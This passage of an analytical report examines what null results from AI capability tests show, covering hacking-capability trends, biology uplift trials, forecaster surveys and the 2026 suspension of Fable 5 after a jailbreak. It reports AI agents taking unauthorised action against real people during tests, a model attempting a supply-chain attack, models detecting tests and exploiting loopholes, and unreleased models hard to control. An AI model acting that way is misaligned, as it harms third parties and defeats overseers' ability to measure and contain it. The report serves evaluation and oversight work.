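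It would help more if testers also committed in advance to what they would publish. An institute could promise to publish a one-line conclusion on every model within six months of testing it, whatever the finding. Readers would then learn nothing from a missing conclusion before the deadline, but would have reason to be suspicious if it was still missing afterwards. The institute would give up some freedom to decide what to publish, and an alarming conclusion might still be dangerous to publish after six months if the model had no working safeguards. It could make an exception for such cases, but then readers would correctly take a missing conclusion as a warning.

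Outside experts with security clearances could also check the classified work. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department give this job to federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. They would assess the standards and how the government applies them, but the agencies would still make the final decision. Their review should catch technical errors, and a reviewer could tell the public whether the tests were sound without revealing the results. But the government funds the centres, so they are a less convincing check on political pressure.

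Some AI companies have started to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

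Readers can infer more from an assessor's silence when the assessor has the right to publish without a veto. If an assessor would publish nine out of ten alarming findings, a reader who put the chance of such a finding at 10% can lower it to about 1% after hearing no warning. If redactions and delays held back half of those warnings, the estimate would fall only to about 6%. The inference therefore depends heavily on how companies use their powers to redact and delay. Readers lose almost nothing when a company removes a customer's name, but removing the result of a biology test would recreate the gap of 2024. Readers could tell these cases apart if every cut were visibly marked and the assessor said whether it changed the conclusion.

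The agreed scope may be a more serious limit than the redactions, because an assessor cannot report on anything it was never allowed to examine. The companies also choose their assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects to this arrangement across the industry and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. METR and the other assessors have access only because the companies invited them, unlike bank examiners, whose regulator can compel a bank to hand over its records.

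## How quickly does a null result go out of date?

A null result describes what testers could get one model to do at the time, and it can go out of date in two ways. Someone may later get more out of the same model with better tools or more computing power, so the result is no longer true. Or a more capable model may come out, so the result is still true but is a poor guide to what attackers can now use. Both are easiest to follow in hacking, because UK AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023 and published many of the scores.

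### More from the same model

Better agent software can raise an unchanged model's score, as Project Naptime did in 2024. Since late 2025, the simpler method of letting the model run for longer has also worked well. Testers limit how many tokens (small pieces of text) a model can read and write in each attempt. Older models gained little from a higher limit because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), newer models can make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than testers usually allow.

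In these tests, each doubling of the token cap added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. As an illustration, UK AISI suggests that a model's success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. An attempt at the 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average, which most criminals could afford. If tokens get cheaper, a null result from a test with a low cap can go out of date even without any new invention.

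A developer can also improve a model without renaming it. In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems, and the model could not complete it. By May the institute had received a newer version of the same model, which completed the attack in three of ten attempts, so the null result had lasted about a month. It was already weak evidence. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the first version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test did not show whether it could attack the industrial part.

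Extra computing power doesn't help on every task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that every model's performance levelled off within its usual computing budget on a public set of healthcare questions. The gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether an attack succeeds. As computing budgets grow, null results on hacking may therefore go out of date faster than null results on laboratory biology, where feedback is slow and often ambiguous.

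### Hacking ability since 2024

New models have changed the results much more. In late 2024, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each solved about a third of the British apprentice-level tasks, with ten attempts per task. The table shows UK AISI's best results from late 2023 to May 2026, most of which are average success rates on single attempts.

| Date | Best result | Token cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|
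| Late 2023 | Under 9% of apprentice-level tasks | 2.5 million |
| 2025 | 50% of apprentice-level tasks | 2.5 million |
| April 2026 | About 93% of practitioner-level and 73% of expert-level tasks | 50 million |
| April 2026 | All 32 steps of "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts | 100 million |
| May 2026 | "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 | 100 million |

The first two rows come from UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, and the practitioner-level figure comes from The Decoder. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, so the success rate at that level rose from zero to 73% in about a year.

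The rows are not all comparable, because UK AISI kept making its tests harder. It began by questioning models in a chat window, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, and then to simulated networks in which a model has to link dozens of steps. It also raised the token cap for the harder tasks, which accounts for part of the improvement between 2025 and 2026. But the later scores are for tasks that need several more years of experience, which makes the improvement look smaller. Models also face no penalty for setting off alarms in the simulated networks, which makes these networks easier than real ones.

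UK AISI measures progress on a single scale, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given probability. For example, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. METR's data on software tasks, a broader skill, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

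Two models released since then, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did considerably better than either trend predicted. UK AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of faster progress, partly because its tasks had become too easy. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them.

Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the estimate depends heavily on the token cap. UK AISI kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models fairly, but newer models gain more from a higher cap. It reports that for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. If the same ratio applied to the whole period, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months.

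### When a test stops separating models

Cybench, the public set of 40 hacking challenges that the US institute used in 2024, is no longer much use for comparing the best models. o1 succeeded in about 35% of its attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports success rates of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 93% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once in 30 attempts at each challenge that Anthropic ran. Anthropic declared the test saturated 14 months after the report on o1.

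Anthropic left out three of the 40 challenges for technical reasons and lack of time. Even if all three were among the 16 long challenges that every model failed in 2024, Opus 4.6 must have solved the other 13. The 2024 failures were some of the joint tests' better evidence of a limit, and they probably did reflect a real limit in the models of the time, but they didn't show how long it would last.

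A saturated test can't produce a null result, so developers have to rely on other evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic had a set of AI research tasks on which a score below 0.6 would rule out a model's being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the danger threshold, but it based this mainly on its staff's impressions, including a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could do the job. The employees may well have been right, since they used the model every day. But outsiders can't rerun the survey, and it is harder to estimate how often a survey would miss the ability than how often a test would.

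### A rule for the expiry date

If a capability grows at a steady rate, a reader can estimate how long a null result will be a good guide to the best available models. Suppose that capability doubles every D months, and that the tested model falls short of a dangerous threshold by a factor m. After t months, the best models will be 2^(t/D) times as capable. They reach the threshold when this equals m, so:

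time until the reassurance expires = D × log₂(m)

For example, suppose an official is worried about models that can complete hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours, and the best model can complete only one-hour tasks. That task length would have to double three times to reach eight hours. At 4.7 months per doubling, the null result would be reassuring for about 14 months.

| Model falls short by | 8-month doubling | 4.7-month doubling | 2.9-month doubling |
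|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4 times | 16 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 8 times | 24 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| 32 times | 40 months | 24 months | 15 months |

The rule would have been too optimistic recently. In mid-2025 the best models had an even chance of completing hacking tasks that take an expert a little over an hour. "The Last Ones" takes an expert about 20 hours, which is roughly 20 times as long, or 4.3 doublings. The 8-month estimate would have put success almost three years away, and the 4.7-month estimate about 20 months away. Within a year, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in most of its attempts. This isn't an entirely fair test of the rule. The model had a much higher token cap, although attackers won't keep to last year's cap either, and the attack is a different kind of task from those behind the trend.

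Readers can allow for this by dividing m by the factor by which better tools or a larger budget could still raise the tested model's horizon. When UK AISI raised the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million, one model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours, a factor of 6. If the one-hour model in the example could gain as much, its real shortfall would be 1.3 times instead of 8, and the reassurance would last about two months instead of 14.

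The rule also assumes that the tested model is one of the best. Kimi K3's poor results on the Chrome flaws, for instance, gave no reassurance about American models that could already exploit them. The rule also requires the model's ability and the threshold to be on the same scale. The 2024 reports gave success rates, not time horizons, so nobody can work out m for o1 from them. Knowing that a model solves 36% of apprentice-level tasks doesn't tell us how far it is from the threshold.

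A null result stays reassuring for longer when the concern is attackers who need a model they can download so that they can remove its safeguards. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that the leading open models it tested matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, so a reader could add four to seven months to the rule's answer. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

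### The safety-buffer argument

Many developers accept that null results expire, but argue that regular testing solves the problem. They expect dangerous abilities to develop gradually, so before a model can run a whole attack on a power company, an earlier model will have been able to do some of the easier parts. If developers test for these warning signs often enough, they will see them early enough to add safeguards. A null result then only has to stay valid until the next test. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the first safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind relied explicitly on such a buffer between warning signs and danger, and OpenAI's did so implicitly.

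Models' progress at hacking gives this argument some support. They completed apprentice-level tasks before expert-level ones, and solved single challenges before they could break into whole networks. Anyone who followed UK AISI's results in 2025 had reason to expect a model like Mythos Preview, though perhaps not so soon.

Barnett and Thiergart describe three ways the buffer can fail. One is that the gap between the warning sign and the danger may be too short for the testing schedule. Suppose a developer tests every six months and the warning sign appears when a model is a factor of 4 below the threshold. At 4.7 months per doubling, the buffer lasts about nine months, enough for at least one test. At 2.9 months, it lasts slightly less than six, so a model could pass one test and be dangerous before the next. Even nine months may leave little time to act if the sign appears just after a test.

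There may also be no warning. The easier ability and the dangerous one could appear together because both depend on the same improvement, such as keeping better track of long tasks. Or the dangerous one could come first. AI models' skills are uneven enough to make this plausible, though the published hacking results contain no clear example.

The remaining danger is a sudden advance, which could come from a new training method or a better way of using existing models. A sixfold gain from a larger token budget would immediately exceed a fourfold buffer. Testers can guard against this by using large token budgets themselves, but they can't test methods nobody has thought of.

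Testers also have to notice the warning sign. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

A failed buffer matters more for some harms than for others. A developer who misses the early signs of a hacking ability can still find the ability in a final test and decide not to release the model. A final test may come too late to prevent loss of control, because a misaligned model could cause harm while the developer is still training it or using it internally.

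### From puzzles to the internet's cryptography

In December 2024, the most notable advance reported in US AISI (2024) was that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no reference model could solve. Two years later, on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. American security agencies had confirmed three days earlier that the discoveries affected systems in current use but did not amount to "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

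At 4.7 months per doubling, the length of task that models can complete would have grown about 34 times between these two achievements, but they also differ in kind. Each Cybench challenge contains a flaw that its designers put there on purpose and know how to exploit, and human teams had already solved every challenge. A model that solves one shows that it can find a known flaw, and nobody outside the competition becomes less secure. The weaknesses announced in 2026 are in the underlying mathematics of systems that people trusted because they had survived repeated attempts to break them. Nobody knew the solutions in advance, and a single weakness of this sort can affect everyone who uses the same method.

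So officials could not have learned from any Cybench score how far o1 was from such a discovery. The expiry rule doesn't help either, because there is no value of m to put into it. Testers could have models attack real cryptography, but a null result would be hard to interpret, since there may be no weakness to find. They could instead use old systems whose flaws are already public, provided those flaws were not described in the model's training data.

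The announcement also supports testing before release. Anthropic and OpenAI looked for the ability before releasing the models, told the government, and gave defenders time to respond. Both companies plan to move their own systems to newer, unaffected standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. But they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell how much warning they had or whether earlier models had shown signs of the ability.

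### Models that have not reached a release test

The models behind the cryptography findings were not public. A pre-release test can be up to date for the public but out of date inside the company, which may already be using a stronger model.

The gap between public and unreleased models may now be large. More than two dozen sources informed Mills's (2026) Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and they said many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. The article reports the fears of unnamed staff, not published test results, so it doesn't show how capable the models are. But it is good evidence that a null result on a public model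 puts no limit on the capabilities of its developer's unreleased models.

A reader can adjust the expiry rule by subtracting the lead that a company's internal models have over its public ones. If a public model falls short of a threshold by a factor of 4, the rule gives about nine months at the 4.7-month rate. If the company's internal models are six months ahead, some could cross the threshold in about three. Outsiders usually don't know the lead, and it would grow if companies kept their best models for internal use, which Mills reports staff were debating. The American testing framework might miss such models, because it calls for access before a model's first release to selected partners, and a model kept for internal use might never be released.

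Keeping a model private prevents the public from misusing it, but does less about theft or loss of control. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A model can act dangerously without a public release. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that during one of its routine hacking tests, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets a victim through software the victim relies on.

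## Have estimates and decisions in fact changed after null results?

The British and American institutes published no risk estimates from before or after the joint tests of 2024, so their reports cannot show whether the results changed anyone's estimate. The closest evidence comes from three studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks experts and skilled forecasters for probabilities, but none of the studies concerns a government test. In one, the institute recorded people's estimates before and after a real null result. In the other two, it mainly asked how people would respond to findings that did not exist yet. The decisions of governments and companies are easier to observe, but it is harder to tell which evidence caused them.

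### A laboratory trial of uplift

After testing o1, the US institute recommended laboratory studies of uplift. The nonprofit Active Site ran a large one in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields. They spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

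Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a stock list that included materials they did not need, but no instructions.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus in the cells. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is a null result on uplift itself.

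The trial did find some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Few people in either group completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given how few people succeeded without AI, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. With these sensitivities and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a null result has likelihood ratios of 0.67 and 0.28. A reader who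 thought there was a 10% chance that AI doubled a novice's odds should therefore lower that estimate to 7%, and a reader who gave the same chance to a tripling should lower it to 3%. These ratios cover any statistically insignificant result, including one in which the AI group did somewhat better. In this trial the AI group did slightly worse, so both estimates should fall a little further.

In modeling bioterrorism, Righetti imagined a trial in which AI enabled an additional 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus. Active Site's main result does not quite rule out an effect of that size. At the top of its 95% confidence interval, people with AI would succeed 2.62 times as often as people without it, or about 17% of the time instead of 6.6%. But the trial's tasks were simpler than making influenza from start to finish, so an effect as large as Righetti imagined is less likely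 than the interval suggests.

The trial also had its own elicitation gap. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and a novice may not know enough to recognise the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since people may get better at using models and developers may build tools that make them easier to use.

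### How forecasters responded to the trial

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the result was known. Respondents estimated the probability that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result.

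The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people (40%) lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. These are Parry and colleagues' own counts, but their summary says that most forecasters revised their predictions down slightly.

This null result could change people's estimates because it surprised them. The median forecaster had expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks without AI and 27% to complete them with it. Someone who had expected AI to make no difference would have had little to revise. Likewise, a reader who already thought o1 would hack about as well as earlier models learned little when the institutes reported that it did in their 2024 tests.

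Even so, the fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is a poor measure of the effect of a null result about AI alone. The forecasters learned at the same time that AI did not help much and that novices without AI succeeded only about half as often as expected. The second finding would make an outbreak seem less likely even in a world without AI. By the second survey, the forecasters had also seen each other's predictions, and three months of other news had passed. No comparison group answered both surveys without learning the trial's result.

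The estimates also moved closer together. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and the range was notably narrower in the second. The trial probably doesn't account for all of this change, because people with extreme estimates often move towards the group after seeing other people's numbers.

The 15 people who had predicted the trial best started with a lower estimate of the outbreak risk, 0.18%, and reduced it to 0.10%. Six of them lowered their estimates, eight kept them the same and one raised them. Their accuracy is some reason to give their views more weight, but they had predicted only how students would do in a laboratory, which is a small part of predicting an outbreak.

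Forecasters' estimates of how many novices could complete a full protocol for making a virus fell considerably more than their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. This is sensible, because ability is only one of the things an outbreak requires.

Parry and colleagues then asked about a future trial with newer models. The median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3% if only 5% of the AI group succeeded at the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. The 25% case assumed that 5% would succeed without AI, so AI would raise the success rate fivefold. The median prediction was well below that, with 7% of an AI group succeeding in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

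The 0.3% is slightly odd because it is higher than the 0.2% that the same panel gave after the real trial, although another disappointing result for AI should, if anything, lower the estimate further. Medians from different questions, and perhaps from different rounds of the survey, need not be consistent. But the mismatch suggests that such a survey can barely measure a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

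### Seven years without a warning

An outbreak in 2028 is a fairly specific harm, and a laboratory trial is relevant to it. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute studied a much broader harm, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who thought this fairly likely and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they read, argued and searched for questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030.

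The most useful question for both groups was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that the best models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The table shows the median answers.

| | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities by 2030 | 25% | 1% |
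| Risk if they find them | 25% | 1.0% |
| Risk if they do not | 22.78% | 0.10% |

More than seven years without such a finding would lower the concerned group's median by about two percentage points. It would not visibly change the sceptics' median, because they already expected evaluators to find nothing. A single null result on one model should have a much smaller effect.

The concerned group's median risk estimate would not rise if evaluators found the abilities. Some members thought the finding would mean danger was closer, while others thought it would be a good sign, because evaluators would have caught the abilities in time and governments might respond. The sceptics' median would rise tenfold, but they thought such a finding was very unlikely.

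Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much the answer would reduce disagreement. They compared every concerned person with every sceptic, 121 pairs in all, and illustrated the result with the pair in the middle. The concerned member, whom the study calls Yael, started at 22.9% and would move to 19.4% after a null result or 30.5% after a positive one. The sceptic, Blake, started at 0.20% and would move to 0.196% or 0.22%. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 1.2 points of the initial 22.7-point gap. (A simple average of the published figures gives about 1.0.) Most of the convergence would come from a null result, which would lower Yael's estimate and barely change Blake's.

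These figures are less precise than they look. The researchers asked directly for the risk if evaluators found the abilities, but calculated the risk if they did not from people's other answers. They also asked almost the same question in a quick version, with about ten minutes per forecast, and the concerned group's median was 20% if evaluators found the abilities and 12% if they did not. Because the same 11 people answered both versions, the difference suggests that none of these medians is reliable to within a few points.

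Another question asked whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release. The median person in each group gave the same risk of catastrophe with or without this requirement. People may have thought that the requirement would do little, or that a government would impose it only if AI had become more frightening, which would cancel out the benefit. Either way, knowing that tests take place was less informative to these groups than knowing what the tests found.

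The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% during the project, but test results had little to do with it. Six of the 11 members lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The median fell more than twice as much in eight weeks as members expected it to fall after seven years of null results. With so few people, the drop may be partly chance, but it makes sense if they thought the long-run risk depended mainly on how governments and companies would respond.

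### Predicted changes and real ones

The third study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how far particular AI capabilities would raise the risk of an epidemic. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

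Most participants thought no model would do this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested the ability and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025.

The survey did not ask people to revise their risk estimates after a null result, but the appropriate change can be roughly calculated. If an expert had thought there was a 5% chance that a model would match the virologists by early 2026, then by conservation of expected evidence, a null result should have lowered the expert's risk estimate only from 0.3% to about 0.24%.

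The experts said that a positive result would multiply their estimate by five. But the first survey about the Active Site trial took place after o3 had met the condition, and its median estimate for a very similar harm was still 0.3%. If respondents had raised their estimates as much as the experts said they would, the median should have been nearer 1.5%.

There are several possible reasons. The two panels included different people, and the second had a higher proportion of superforecasters. Some respondents may not have heard about o3, or may have decided the virology test was easier than they had assumed. Others may have expected safeguards to limit the danger. In the earlier survey, the median expert thought the risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The median estimate fell back to 0.4% if companies also kept model weights private and protected the models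 against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders.

Whatever the reason, the comparison suggests that people's predictions of how they would respond may be poor evidence of how they will. This applies to the 0.7% that forecasters gave for a fivefold uplift and to the conditional estimates in the 2023 study. In the three studies, only the fall from 0.3% to 0.2% followed a real null result, and that fall had several causes.

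### Releases and rules

Anthropic and OpenAI went ahead with their releases in 2024, but companies that had already decided to release would have done the same. Null results usually let existing plans continue, so it is hard to tell from the outside whether the results had any influence, and the institutes did not claim any.

Anthropic also did not withdraw Sonnet when testers got past its safeguards. This may have been reasonable, since the model was not very good at hacking. If that was why Anthropic kept it available, the null result on capability affected the decision by making the safeguard failure seem tolerable. But neither Anthropic nor the institutes gave that reason.

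By the summer of 2026 the evidence on capability was very different. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 2 June executive order on voluntary testing, opens by praising the removal of regulation. A summary from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) gives more background, describing the risks from systems that can find unknown software flaws, write working exploits and run complex cyber operations with little human help.

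Anthropic reported on 30 June that it had worked with the government on this approach for the past ten weeks, which implies a start around 21 April. Also in April, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed a whole simulated attack on a corporate network. The timing is consistent with the government responding to a demonstrated ability, but it doesn't establish which result, if any, prompted the order.

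### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest case of a government acting on a finding came ten days after the order. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defending their systems.

Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. This result was about the safeguards and did not show that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and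 exploiting software flaws, so Fable's safety depended on its safeguards.

A source close to the company told Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called officials about a report that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration that night or the next morning. On Friday afternoon the government put both models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it cut off everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict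 access to the most advanced models.

The finding behind all this seems to have been modest. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers had prompted the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic tested could write the exploit code.

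Anthropic in effect answered the warning with a relative null result. It made a version of this argument on 12 June, but that did not stop the order. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had received the Amazon report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response did not seem to match what the report contained.

Officials saw it differently. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that there would have been no order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Politico reported that officials felt they had "proof" that Amazon's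 findings raised national security concerns, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in downplaying the finding. The government's letter gave no specifics, so officials may have had evidence that they did not share. Other motives may also have played a part. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, although Sacks denied any connection. Axios could not explain why Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had done something so damaging to the company.

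The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique Amazon's researchers had used to break the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic reports that government testers at the US institute tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

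If the institute thought that highly of the old safeguards, the repair may not have mattered most to officials. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for research. The tests may have helped to end the dispute, but nobody outside the talks can separate the tests' effect from the effect of these promises.

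### Do alarming findings count for more?

The 2024 and 2026 cases differ in too many ways to show that governments ignore reassuring results and act on frightening ones. Between the two, the models became far better at hacking, a new administration took office and the government began to use export controls against a single model. OpenAI's limited initial release of GPT-5.6 in 2026 doesn't settle the question either. Lawfare reported in October that the government had asked for the limit, but the request alone does not show that a test result prompted it. Officials could also have been following the precedent they had just set with Fable.

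The week of the Fable release allows a better comparison because the model and the government stayed the same. Officials did not object to the release after thousands of hours of testing found no universal jailbreak. One report of a narrow jailbreak then led to a shutdown about a day after Amazon's call. Officials clearly gave that report more weight than the earlier tests.

That may be reasonable, because an unexpected warning should change people's estimates more than one more reassuring result. A mistake about a model as capable as Mythos 5 could also be very harmful, so even a small rise in the estimated danger might justify a short pause.

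How large the rise should have been depends on what the Amazon report was evidence for. It was nearly conclusive evidence that someone could get past Fable's safeguards in some way, but Anthropic had said at launch that this was probably unavoidable for any model. It was much weaker evidence that criminals could reach the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous. If every public model could do the tasks in the report, the report would look almost the same whether or not those abilities were secure, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1. The ratio would be somewhat higher if a jailbreak that works on harmless tasks can often be extended to harmful ones. On the published evidence, the government's reaction looks out of proportion, though officials had only a few hours to judge the report.

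The government has since given null results a more definite role. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. A person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Under such a rule, a developer whose model tests below the bar avoids a review, so a null result directly affects when the public gets the model. Developers therefore have a reason to want null results, which makes it more important that testers try hard to elicit dangerous capabilities.

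Anthropic has proposed a way to decide in advance how much a jailbreak should count. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that would score each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could discover it

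Under the first point, the response to a jailbreak would depend partly on a comparison with reference models. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on this scale, and officials would have had an agreed reason to wait for a repair. A shared scale would also help companies and governments cooperate, because each would know in advance what would make the others act. But the companies drafting the scale would be scoring jailbreaks of their own models and their rivals', so a government institute would need to be able to check the scores.

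## Why do reassured and worried readers draw opposite lessons from the same report?

Anthropic and the officials who shut down Fable in June 2026 disagreed about how much one modest finding proved. Readers of the 2024 reports had disagreed in a similar way, with much less at stake. Bias explains some of these disagreements, but two people who reason without error can also disagree more after reading the same report than they did before.

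### What readers made of the 2024 reports

The Sonnet report alarmed the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. With bioinformatics tools, the model could match experts on DNA and protein sequences, and jailbreaks had defeated its safeguards. The group thought such a model could help someone engineer a dangerous organism, and compared this to biologists offering to design viruses for terrorists for free. It argued that a company in any other industry would have to recall its main product if it failed safety tests. It added that rivals' models might be worse, since Anthropic had a reputation for taking more care.

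The group had its facts right, but its comparison with virus designers goes too far. Sonnet matched the experts on multiple-choice questions about ordinary research, and without tools it scored below them in most categories. The group also left out the hacking tests, in which Sonnet did about as well as public models. The recall argument is stronger because the institutes showed that the safeguards failed. But other public models had similar weaknesses, so recalling Sonnet alone would have achieved little.

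Others were calmer. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summed up Sonnet's results as "slightly more dangerous than before" in *AI #91* (2024), an issue of his weekly newsletter, TheZvi. The issue also quoted the policy analyst Divyansh Kaushik, who listed both the model's strengths and its weaknesses in biology and hacking.

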